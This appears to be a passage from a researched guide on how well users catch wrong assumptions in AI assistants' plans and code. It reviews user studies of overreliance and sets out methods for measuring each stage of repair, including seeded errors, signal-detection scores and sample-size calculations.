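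The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One could edit the plans, another could correct the agent's actions as it carried out the plans, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The table gives the answers of the 127 people who could not edit the plans, calculated from the published averages. The last column shows how often the agent succeeded when users could change neither the plan nor the actions.

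| Task | Plan | Trusted by | Correct result without user involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 95% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Averaged over the tasks, people trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones. Some of the trust in flawed plans was less misplaced than it looks, because the flawed credit card plan usually led to the right result. The currency plan is a clearer case of misplaced trust because it never worked as written. It put both transactions in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left out one transaction. The plan mentioned everything the user had asked for, so users could notice the fault only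 if they knew how the agent would carry out the plan.

Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate, even though 104 of the 121 people who had the chance edited at least one. Edits raised the quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4 on a five-point scale, and the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But they made all three correct plans worse, and average plan quality fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. In the alarm task, the agent succeeded for 89% to 95% of people who left the plan alone and for 75% to 82% of those who could edit it. Editing also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

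He and colleagues suggest that the plans looked trustworthy because they were clearly structured and covered the request. One participant said they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far behind current models, so we can infer little from it about how often a plan is wrong today. Users' reaction to a well-written plan is less likely to have changed, since newer models write at least as fluently.

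### Missing a mistake while looking for one

People might do better if they knew their job was to judge one short item. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. It can serve as a test, much like the tests and acceptance criteria that Aporia and Waypoint use to record what the software must do.

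Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion about its result. They had to assume the function was right and decide whether the assertion described its behaviour correctly. The assertions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and the researchers balanced correct and incorrect ones.

In one example, the function returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion looks plausible but checks for a result that keeps duplicates from the first list. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], and the assertion raises an error because it checks for [1, 1].

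The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, so it didn't indicate which judgements to recheck. They had some ability to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, since they accepted fewer of the latter, but they leaned towards acceptance even when checking was the whole task.

Explaining the assertions in plain English did not improve accuracy overall. Some assertions came with a comment, which could be accurate, too strict, too loose or wrong. Poor comments led to worse judgements than accurate ones did, but they raised average confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25. In separate think-aloud sessions with ten developers, many compared the parts of the assertion with the function's description. An assertion can pass this check if it mentions the right things, even if its logic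 fails in a case the reader doesn't think of.

So attaching a test to an editable assumption doesn't guarantee that the user will notice when the test is wrong. A short explanation above the test may make the user more confident but no more accurate. An example input with its expected output, as in TiCoder, might be easier to judge, but Kaufman and colleagues did not test that format.

### Asking people to name an assumption

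Forcing questions, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, are meant to interrupt this easy acceptance. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested them on AI-written plans with 214 participants recruited online in Britain and the United States. Each participant reviewed a plan and a finished draft for five writing tasks. GPT-4o had produced the plans and drafts in advance, so everyone saw the same text.

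Three plans contained a seeded error, a mistake that the researchers had placed there on purpose, and each draft followed its plan.

| Task | Seeded error in the plan |
|---|---|
| Write a short library notice | None (warm-up) |
| Analyse reviews of a productivity app | A wrong step |
| Write a persuasive essay | None |
| Reorganise minutes of a council meeting | A missing step |
| Summarise a news article | Irrelevant extra steps |

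For each task, participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready both were to use. They then did the exercise assigned to their group, rated readiness again and wrote feedback for the AI. The researchers offered a bonus for good feedback.

The group with no exercise (60 people) only had to click "Proceed". In the assumptions exercise (45 people), participants selected at least one step of the plan and said what the AI might have assumed when it chose that step. They could pick from options written by GPT-4o or type their own answer. In the what-if exercise (50 people), participants chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. The remaining 59 people did the assumptions exercise and then the what-if exercise. No answer counted as wrong in either exercise.

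The researchers measured overreliance, meaning acceptance of the AI's output when it is wrong, from the written feedback on the three flawed plans. They counted a comment as overreliant if the participant had accepted the plan or draft despite the seeded error. They also calculated accuracy across all five tasks, giving credit for finding an error or for correctly reporting none.

These are the significant differences. Cramér's *V* and *r* both measure the size of an effect, with 0 meaning no difference.

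| Measure | Difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Lower with assumptions than with what-if | *V* = 0.19 |
| Accuracy | Higher with assumptions than with what-if | *V* = 0.12 |
| Changed the readiness rating | More often with assumptions than with no exercise | *V* = 0.12 |
| Changed the readiness rating | More often with assumptions than with what-if | *V* = 0.12 |
| Mental demand of the exercise | Lower with assumptions than with both exercises | *r* = 0.12 |
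| Helpfulness of the exercise | Higher with both exercises than with assumptions | *r* = 0.17 |
| Helpfulness of the exercise | Higher with both exercises than with what-if | *r* = 0.10 |

These effects are small. If about half of the judgements were overreliant, a *V* of 0.19 would mean a gap of about 19 percentage points. The calculation also treats each person's three judgements as if they came from three different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

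The group that did the assumptions exercise had the lowest rate of overreliance, but its rate was significantly lower only than that of the what-if group, which had the highest. The difference from the group that did no exercise was not significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether naming assumptions helped people or imagining failures distracted them. Ghosh and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively, without increasing mental load. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

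An analysis in the paper's appendix, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, makes the result harder to trust. It puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions exercise, 42% for both exercises, 52% for no exercise and 58% for the what-if exercise, the exact reverse of the order in the main results. The differences between tasks are also reversed, with accuracy higher on the flawed plans instead of lower.

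The simplest explanation is that the analysis counted wrong judgements but the text reports them as correct ones. In that case, the adjusted accuracy would be 67% with the assumptions exercise and 48% without any exercise, which would be good evidence for the exercise. If the labels are right, the exercise made people less accurate. The published figures aren't enough to tell which is true.

The experiment also combines two things that an assistant could offer separately. In the assumptions exercise, participants saw possible assumptions written by GPT-4o and had to answer a question. No group saw the assumptions without the question, so any benefit could have come from seeing them, having to respond to them, or both.

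Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the exercise might help. Before any exercise, five concentrated on the draft, four read the plan first and three used the plan only for reference. Both exercises led people to return to steps they had not inspected and source material they had overlooked. One person had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. When prompted about assumptions during the exercise, this person noticed that the plan relied on information missing from the source.

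Combining the exercises did not significantly reduce overreliance, even though people rated the combination most helpful. The paper reports that users found the what-if exercise more helpful than the assumptions exercise, but the difference in ratings was not significant. Of the 12 interviewees, six preferred the assumptions exercise and four preferred the what-if exercise. The safer conclusion is that the option people rated most helpful did not produce the best results.

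### Choosing a remedy

A required question is most useful when the user knows something the assistant can't find out. Most people can say whether a report on Nivea should include Nivea Men. They are much less reliable when asked to find a fault in the assistant's logic, as the programmers' judgements of assertions show.

This affects when the expected-loss rule favors asking. In the earlier examples, where users corrected 90% of the wrong assumptions they were asked about, asking became better than displaying an assumption once the expected loss exceeded 3 minutes. If users catch only 49%, as with the incorrect assertions, and the other figures stay the same, the threshold rises to about 17 minutes. That strengthens the case for asking users what they want and having the assistant check facts about the data on its own.

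The timing and subject of a question may also matter. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on everyday decisions, people who answered questions about their preferences before seeing a recommendation became more likely to accept faulty ones. The exercises in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment came after people had seen the plan and made them look at it again. A question that makes users recheck the work seems less likely to reassure them falsely, though neither experiment compared the two kinds of question.

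Waypoint accepts assumptions by default, which avoids the needless clicks that can lead users to approve automatically. For a harmless assumption, such as the layout of a table, it matters little if the user never reads it. But default acceptance does nothing to make users look, so the assistant should wait for an explicit answer when an assumption is behind a payment or the deletion of a file.

An assistant can also flag the few items that matter most, as Waypoint does with important decisions. Felder and colleagues cite code review research in which directing people's limited attention made them more aware of risky changes, but they did not test Waypoint's flags separately from its other features. Flags depend on the assistant recognising what is important, and users may assume an unflagged item is safe.

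A general warning about risk is probably not enough to make users check a plan. In a small pilot for the *Plan-Then-Execute* study, people rated the currency, credit card and repair tasks as riskier than the other three, but participants in the main experiment trusted the flawed plans for those tasks just as often as the correct plans for the others. A mark should instead show users what to check. For the currency plan, it could read "this step contains two transactions, but the agent can carry out only one".

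Showing a result first suits people who skim plans because they expect to judge the outcome. He and colleagues propose that the agent simulate the plan and its execution, then let the user review both and decide whether to step in. One of their participants described a similar cycle of planning, testing, observing and planning again. Several users of Stepwise and Phasewise also wanted to see a result before steering.

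Seeing a result helps only if the user can recognise when it is wrong. In the trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could correct each action as it happened, the success rate rose from about 5% to 23%, but more than three-quarters still ended up with the wrong trip. Anyone who compared the itinerary with the request could have seen the mismatch, but most people evidently didn't catch it.

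The assumption in the Nivea ranking is even harder to notice, because nothing in the ranking looks wrong. Showing the ranking beside the version that includes Nivea Men would let the user see what difference the assumption makes. This works for calculations that are easy to repeat, but before an action that affects the outside world, the assistant needs to run a simulation or ask the user.

### Whether required questions become routine

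A forcing question may lose its effect once people have answered it many times. If one assumption in twenty is wrong, a user who always answers "yes" is right 95% of the time and finishes sooner than one who checks, which reinforces the habit of saying "yes". The interviewee who kept pressing Enter had already learned this habit from ordinary confirmations, and one participant in the Aporia study admitted to clicking "yes" on some design questions within a single session.

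The assumptions exercise is harder to answer without thinking than a plain confirmation, because the options change with each step. Participants looked at the assumptions behind several steps on average, though only one was required. This suggests they were engaged, but they had only five tasks and could earn a bonus for good feedback. Since no answer was wrong, a tired user could pick any option and continue.

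People may also resist the questions that get them to check. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing people to think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Users of a commercial product would probably look for a way to switch such questions off.

These experiments were all too short to answer the objection. Ghosh and colleagues ran sessions of about an hour, and the studies of assertions and of plan-then-execute agents took no longer. The longer records, two months of HULA use at Atlassian and seven months of code reviews, show how people behaved, but neither involved testing a way to keep them attentive.

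Yu and colleagues propose remedies for code review. A team could rotate reviewers, recheck changes approved during a long unbroken run, or show reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside later defects. The last addresses the cause of the habit most directly, because it shows people the mistakes their quick approvals let through. An assistant could similarly tell the user when an assumption they accepted turned out to be wrong. These proposals are untested too, so a builder who relies on required questions should keep them few and save them for actions that are hard to undo.

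## Testing whether a design works

A wrong assumption gets repaired only if the assistant states it, the user reads it, recognises it as wrong and corrects it, and the assistant follows the correction. A builder who measures only the final result can learn that a tool failed, but not which of these steps to fix.

### Five rates and their product

Suppose an assistant makes 100 wrong assumptions. The rates below are hypothetical, and each applies only to the assumptions that got through the previous stage.

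| Stage | Rate | Wrong assumptions remaining on the path to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant states the assumption | 0.8 | 80 |
| The user reads it | 0.5 | 40 |
| The user recognises it as wrong | 0.6 | 24 |
| The user corrects it | 0.9 | 21.6 |
| The assistant follows the correction | 0.9 | 19.4 |

The tool repairs about 19 of the 100, even though three of the five rates are at least 0.8. Raising the reading rate from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase the total to 31, while raising the stating rate from 0.8 to 0.95 would increase it only to 23. Because the rates multiply, improving the lowest one can increase the total the most.

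The rates can also affect one another. An assistant that states more assumptions produces a longer list, which people may read less carefully. If the stating rate rises to 0.95 but the reading rate falls to 0.4, the tool repairs 18 wrong assumptions, slightly fewer than before.

Multiplying the three middle rates gives *q*, the chance that a user corrects a wrong assumption shown on the screen. Here *q* is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27. With the values used earlier for the expected-loss rule, showing an assumption was never the best choice when *q* was below 0.225, so this tool's list would be barely worth showing.

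### Where programmers lost track of a defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured a similar sequence for defects in code. They had 36 programmers each build six short Python functions with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a seeded error that passed the automatic checks. For example, one billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

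| What the programmer did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed another two defects in other ways, for a total of 28. They did extra checks in 92% of cases, which would have looked careful if the researchers had logged nothing else, but they fixed the defect in only 39%. Generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code, accounted for the largest part of this gap. In five cases, output that revealed the defect was on the screen, but the programmer didn't see what it meant.

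### Measuring and logging each stage

The same approach works for assumptions if the builder knows in advance which ones are wrong.

| Stage | Measure | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Share of known wrong assumptions that appear in the list | Every version of the list, with an identifier for each item |
| Read | Share of those that the user can later pick out as having been on the list | Time on screen, evidence opened, answers to a memory test |
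| Recognised | Share of those that the user judges to be wrong | Comments, queries about the data, answers to a final review |
| Corrected | Share of those that the user replaces with something right | The text before and after, by whatever route the user changed it |
| Followed | Share of right corrections that produce the intended behaviour | The prompt, the code before and after, and test results |

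The first stage can be done without users. The builder runs the assistant on tasks with known traps, such as the Nivea sub-brands, and counts how often the trap appears in the list of assumptions. A vague item such as "the data are clean" shouldn't count, because a user couldn't use it to correct the filter.

Reading is harder to measure, because time on screen can include time when the user is looking elsewhere. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) logged how long users of Clover, a code-completion tool, took to act after a suggestion appeared. Clover sometimes suggested a deliberately unsuitable line, such as one that decreased a counter the student needed to increase. Among 55 students, those who waited longer tended to accept fewer of these lines, but the correlation was only −0.26.

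Accepting a large share of suggestions with the Tab key correlated much more strongly with accepting the unsuitable lines (0.73), partly because those lines were among the suggestions.

Logged activity can also be a misleading measure of attention, because someone reading carefully may look idle. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who fixed a hidden defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Cursor movement didn't distinguish the two groups, and eye movements didn't do so reliably.

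A memory test is more direct. At the end of the session, the builder shows the user some assumptions that were on the list and some that weren't, and asks which ones appeared. The result will somewhat underestimate how much of the list the user read, because people forget things they have read. Testing earlier would teach users to study the list.

A log of edits doesn't show every mistake users noticed, because a user may notice one but not know how to change it, or may not think it worth the trouble. In a final review, the builder can ask users to mark each assumption as right or wrong, then compare the marks with the logged edits. The number marked wrong but never edited shows how many assumptions users doubted but didn't correct, though it will include some mistakes they first spotted during the review.

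For the last two stages, the builder should count comments, chat messages and direct changes to the code as well as edits to the list. The paired-run test can then measure whether the assistant follows corrections, provided the test uses users' own wording. Corrections written by the builder are likely to be clearer than a user's correction such as "what about Nivea Men?".

The share of errors that get fixed won't exactly match the product of the five rates, because some users will fix the code without looking at the list and the assistant may catch some mistakes itself. The builder should record that share separately. If it is well above the product, many errors are being fixed without the list.

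### Seeded errors, natural errors and sound assumptions

With seeded errors, every participant faces the same mistakes and the builder knows how many there are to find. Natural errors are more realistic, but someone has to search each session for them and will miss some. A builder can use seeded errors to compare designs, and natural errors to check that the seeded ones resemble the assistant's real mistakes.

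A seeded assumption must also match the code. If the list reads "brand is exactly Nivea" but the code accepts Nivea Men, a participant who checks the output will rightly find nothing wrong. Seeding can't measure the first stage, because the builder puts the assumption on the list by hand.

Some studies instead choose tasks that the assistant gets wrong unaided, which requires enough trial runs to confirm that it fails. Kazemitabaar and colleagues ran each task ten times on each system, but if a single system fails all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% requires 59 failures in a row.

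In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of calculation for tests of how well people work with AI, and advise repeating the runs whenever the model changes. In about 700 simulated runs, they found that a current model could overcome many familiar ways of making a task hard, so a trap that worked in 2024 may no longer test the user.

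The study also needs sound assumptions, because otherwise a user who changed everything would get a perfect score. Needless changes can spoil correct work, as happened when people edited correct plans in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment. Peh and colleagues treat checking as signal detection, a method that measures the ability to tell right from wrong separately from a general readiness to object. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring the same way and distinguishes whether a warning sign is available from whether the person notices it.

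Let *H* be the share of wrong assumptions that users reject and *F* the share of sound ones they reject. Their ability to tell the two apart is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A value of 0 means that users reject wrong and sound assumptions equally often.

In Kaufman and Murali's study, programmers rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, a *d′* of about 0.62. If a new design raised these figures to 70% and 46%, users would catch many more errors, but *d′* would stay at about 0.62. They would be more suspicious but no better at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones. That could still be worthwhile before a payment, where a missed error does far more harm than a needless correction.

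If a user rejects all the wrong assumptions or none of the sound ones, *z* is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of items before calculating each share.

### Versions to compare

A study needs at least three versions of the tool, with the same model and tasks.

| Version | What the user sees | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Code and results, with no assumptions | The starting point |
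| Fixed | The same, plus a list the user can't edit | Against hidden: the effect of seeing assumptions |
| Editable | The same list, with edits that change later steps | Against fixed: the effect of being able to edit them |

The assistant should write the list of assumptions in all three versions, even when the interface hides it, because writing it may change the code that follows. Everything else should stay the same, including any pause before the code and whether users can edit the code or send follow-up prompts. In the Stepwise experiment, several of these features also differed between versions.

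A builder who also wants to test whether asking questions helps needs a fourth version that asks the user about the same assumptions it would otherwise list. If the assumptions differed, a good result could come from the choice of topics rather than from having to answer.

### Results, ratings and what users believe

The main outcome should be whether the finished work is correct, as judged by tests participants never see. For the Nivea task, the small table from the paired-run test would be enough. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) suggest judging reliance on a model by whether users achieve their goals, if necessary days or weeks later. They also recommend planting errors and tracking how people verify the output, since someone who seldom checks may be overrelying even when the answers are right.

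Trust and confidence ratings can't replace these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice and concluded that such ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers left a hidden defect in place 43 times, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings are still useful for predicting whether people would keep using the tool.

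The builder should also find out what users think the code does, as Kasibatla and colleagues did with Aporia. The builder might turn off the screen and ask a participant, "Would a Nivea Men product with a rating of 4.9 appear in your list?", then run the code on such a product to check the answer. It also helps to ask what the participant wanted. Suppose they wanted the product included, but the code leaves it out. If they believe it is included, the tool has misled them. If they know it is missing, they have noticed the fault but haven't fixed it.

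It is hard to choose when to ask participants what they wanted. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants could decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice, so researchers could see whether the advice changed their minds. But asking about sub-brands at the start would reveal the trap. The builder can hide the question among several about harmless choices, or ask it only of a separate group with similar knowledge.

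Participants should resemble the people who will use the tool. All but two of the reviewed studies relied on novices. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, self-rated beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. When an assumption is about a shop's brands, knowledge of the shop may matter more than skill in Python or experience with agents.

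### Sessions long enough for habits to form

People tend to be most alert in a short study. They know they are being watched, and if many errors are seeded, they soon learn to expect more. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through the session, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may explain some of the improvement, but users at work don't get a report on the mistakes they missed.

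The order of tasks may also affect how many defects people fix. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that clustering errors could make users look more vigilant than they would normally be.

Errors in a good assistant are rare, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, cites evidence that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors. A study with realistic error rates has to be very large. If one assumption in twenty is wrong, participants have to see 3,300 assumptions to encounter 165 wrong ones. They can't do this in one sitting, since participants in a pilot by Kaufman and Murali began to lose attention after judging ten assertions.

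A better test is to plant occasional errors in a tool that people already use. With 40 users per version and one planted error per user each week, the builder would have 160 cases per version after four weeks. Comparing the first week with the last would show whether users were checking less, provided the builder shuffled the errors so that the harder ones didn't all come late.

If a study plants wrong assumptions in real work, the tool must remove each one before the work reaches a customer or a shared system. The study also needs ethical approval if users don't know about the planted assumptions beforehand. Hutchison and colleagues obtained approval for Clover, whose users weren't told in advance about the deliberately unsuitable suggestions.

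### How many attempts a study needs

The Stepwise experiment shows how easily a study can be too small. Participants needed 13 hints in 36 attempts with chat and 8 in 36 with Stepwise. Treating these as 36% and 22% of attempts is a simplification, because a participant could receive two hints in one attempt. To detect a difference between two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of attempts needed with each version is roughly

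*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For a test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real, *z*₂ is 0.84. With *p*₁ = 13/36 and *p*₂ = 8/36, the formula gives

*n* = 7.85 × 0.4035 / 0.0193 ≈ 164,

or 165 attempts per version to be safe. With only 36, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size was about one in four. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that Stepwise made no difference. And if the true difference were half as large, the study would need about 710 attempts per version.

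The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by the same person usually aren't. In the Stepwise experiment, one participant accounted for three of the seven unsuccessful attempts. Let *ρ* be the correlation between two attempts by one person. Its effect on the sample size depends on how the builder assigns people to versions.

| Design, with two attempts per person on each version used | Multiply *n* by | Attempts per version if *ρ* = 0.3 | People needed for two versions |
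|---|---|---|---|
| Each person uses one version | 1 + *ρ* | 215 | 216 |
| Each person uses both versions | 1 − *ρ* | 116 | 58 |

A within-subjects study needs fewer people because each person's general skill affects their results with both versions and cancels out in the comparison. The second row assumes that it cancels fully. If people who do well with one version don't do equally well with the other, the reduction in sample size shrinks or disappears. Participants may also carry suspicion from one version to the other, so a study of habits may still need separate groups.

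Adding people to a study doesn't make up for having too few tasks. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers fixed between 8% and 75% of the hidden defects, depending on the task. The result of a study with only two tasks may depend mostly on which two the builder picked. The analysis should include terms for both the person and the task, and the builder should choose the main outcome before seeing the data.

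### Signs of failure and their likely causes

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| High ratings, but as many errors as before | Users feel in control without noticing more wrong assumptions | The reading and recognition rates |
| Many edits, but unchanged code | The edit never reached the prompt, or an old plan is still there | The prompt, then a paired-run test |
| Errors that never appear on the list | The model doesn't recognise its own choices | The stating rate for each kind of assumption |
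| Users remember a wrong assumption but accept it | They lack the knowledge or evidence to judge it | Whether the relevant data appear beside it |
| More corrections of wrong and sound assumptions alike | Users have become more suspicious | *d′* and the cost of needless corrections |
| Right corrections, but worse final results | Regeneration has overwritten other work | Steps that don't depend on the edited assumption |
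| Correct code that users describe wrongly | The model or its tests caught the errors without the user | What users wanted and what they believe |
| Fewer corrections each week | Users have stopped checking, or the assistant has improved | The correction rate for seeded errors |
| Fewer errors in every version after an update | The new model no longer falls into the traps | New runs without a user |

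A low number of edits isn't on the list because it is hard to interpret unless the builder has deliberately planted errors. If users don't edit the displayed assumptions but the planted errors are gone from the finished work, the builder should find out how else they were corrected before redesigning the edit button.
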